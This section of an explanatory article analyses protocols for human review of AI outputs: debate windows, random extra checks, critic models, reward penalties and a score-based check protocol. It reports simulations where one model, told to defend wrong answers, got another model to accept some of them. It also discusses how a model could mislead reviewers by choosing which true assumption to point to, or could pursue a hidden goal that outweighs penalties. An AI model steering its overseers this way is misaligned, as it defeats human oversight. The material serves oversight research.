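The opponent can use the same arithmetic. Holland and colleagues propose letting it challenge the average error over a window of recent rounds. Quadrupling the window's length halves the smallest detectable shift, but gives the judge more to check. They prove that an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater that makes a detectable shift wins less than 1% of the time.

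They measure what the record of the debate reveals, not whether a person notices or believes it, and they report no experiments. Still, a model that gives a pointer can steer in the same way whenever several assumptions are worth checking, because it can name any of them without saying anything false. A reviewer can't average over a single pointer, but an organisation could look for patterns across thousands, such as a model often questioning the trading cards of some importers and never those of others.

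### Random extra checks

One remedy is for the reviewer to check the named assumption and another chosen at random. This covers both assumptions in the two-assumption example, but with twenty it would usually miss a single false one.

Random checks don't always beat a demanding rule. In the hiring example, the employer could ask applicants to state both scores, check one at random, and hire them unless the checked score is false. Every undeserving applicant can state one score truthfully, inflate the other, and have an even chance of being hired. Half of all applicants are undeserving, so the error rate is 1/4 again.

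Random checks work better when the facts matter only in combination. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a lawyer who claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and a judge who has time to investigate only one. If each witness is equally likely to have given any of ten accounts, a random check leads to the wrong decision in 5% of cases, compared with 9% for the best rule that doesn't use chance.

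In another of their examples, a request is justified if at least two of three facts are favourable, and each fact is favourable half the time. Under the best rule, the speaker names two facts they claim are favourable, and a coin toss decides which one is checked. This rule errs in 18.75% of cases, compared with 25% for the best rule without a coin. A model could similarly name two assumptions without knowing which one the reviewer will check. This would deter it from including a false one, but would do little if it had two safe assumptions to name.

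### Letting a second model choose

A critic that could always identify the false assumption would be the best source of a pointer, but real critics can't always do this. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports simulations in which a second model could accept another model's answer, reject it or challenge the weakest part of the argument. The table shows how often the second model accepted an answer that its author had not changed.

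| Questions | Author and second model | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

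Haiku was useful on the GPQA questions, but on the harder exam it accepted wrong answers at least as readily as right ones. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the GPQA questions, Haiku accepted 12 of 198. When they also told Sonnet that it was facing a smaller model and had to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, an increase that could be due to chance.

No people took part in these simulations, and the second model both chose what to challenge and gave a verdict. A model that only has to direct a human reviewer may have an easier task.

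### Penalties for errors found elsewhere

Glazer and Rubinstein assume that the listener can't punish a false claim, but a developer can do so in training by lowering the model's reward. Suppose the model earns 1 point when its output is approved, and loses *F* points if an audit later finds an error in that output outside the named assumption.

In the earlier customs example, the reading of "only" had a 30% chance of being false and the clerk a 60% chance of noticing, compared with 5% and almost zero for the match between the cartons and the samples. If audits later find 5% of the errors that remain, the model's average reward is roughly:

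- for naming the reading: 0.82 − 0.002*F*
- for naming the cartons: 1.00 − 0.015*F*

Naming the reading earns a higher score only if the penalty *F* is above about 14 points. With a smaller penalty, training would favour the pointer that the clerk can't use. If audits found only 1% of errors, the penalty would have to be about 70 points. A developer could instead audit more training outputs thoroughly, which would allow a smaller penalty.

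This calculation assumes that the model gains only approval. Holland and colleagues warn that if the model also pursues a hidden goal, the gain from that goal may outweigh a penalty for inaccurate reports. Penalties also have no effect on a model already in use unless the developer trains it further.

In theory, changing the speaker's rewards can make a large difference. Burdea and colleagues cite Carroll and Egorov, who showed in 2019 that with certain rewards for the speaker, a listener who checks one fact can learn everything the speaker knows. The card game's simple reward for a yes is not one of those rewards.

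### Counting only passed checks

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* also describes a protocol in which a persuasive explanation doesn't count as evidence. Suppose a reviewer wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a wrong output. The reviewer keeps a running score and does the following:

1. Start the score at 1.
2. Choose a check by a method that has a known chance of exposing a wrong output, such as drawing from a complete list of requirements.
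3. If the check fails, reject the output.
4. If it passes, divide the score by *q*, the highest probability that a wrong output would pass, allowing for the reviewer's own mistakes.
5. Accept the output when the score reaches 1/0.05 = 20. If time runs out before then, reject it.

When the output is wrong, each check has a probability of at most *q* of multiplying the score by 1/*q*, and otherwise ends the review. So the score can't rise on average. Since it starts at 1, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, whatever the model outputs.

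The number of checks needed can be impractical. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements, and the reviewer does each check correctly 90% of the time. If only one requirement fails, *q* is 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991, and the reviewer needs 332 passed checks. Going through the whole list twice would take 200 checks and miss the problem only 1% of the time, if the reviewer's mistakes were independent. A long review also makes it more likely that a correct schedule will fail because of a reviewer's mistake.

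The protocol does much better when each check is likely to expose an error. A well-known random test for matrix multiplication detects a wrong result at least half the time. In the paper's example, five such tests limit the chance of accepting a wrong result to 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for redoing the whole multiplication. Both figures use assumed rates of human error, and nobody has tested the protocol with people.

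Reviewers can combine this protocol with the model's pointers if they fix in advance how often they will check at random instead. Each passed check then counts for less. If half the checks of the conference schedule were random, the reviewer would need 665 passes. A reviewer who always followed the pointers would have no guaranteed chance of exposing an error, so the score would stay at 1 however many checks passed. But a failed check would still be a good reason to reject the output.

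The protocol needs checks with a known chance of exposing a mistake. A customs office could use it for invoice lines, which the office can list and compare with records, but not to settle how to read "only", because nobody can say what that chance is for a disputed interpretation.
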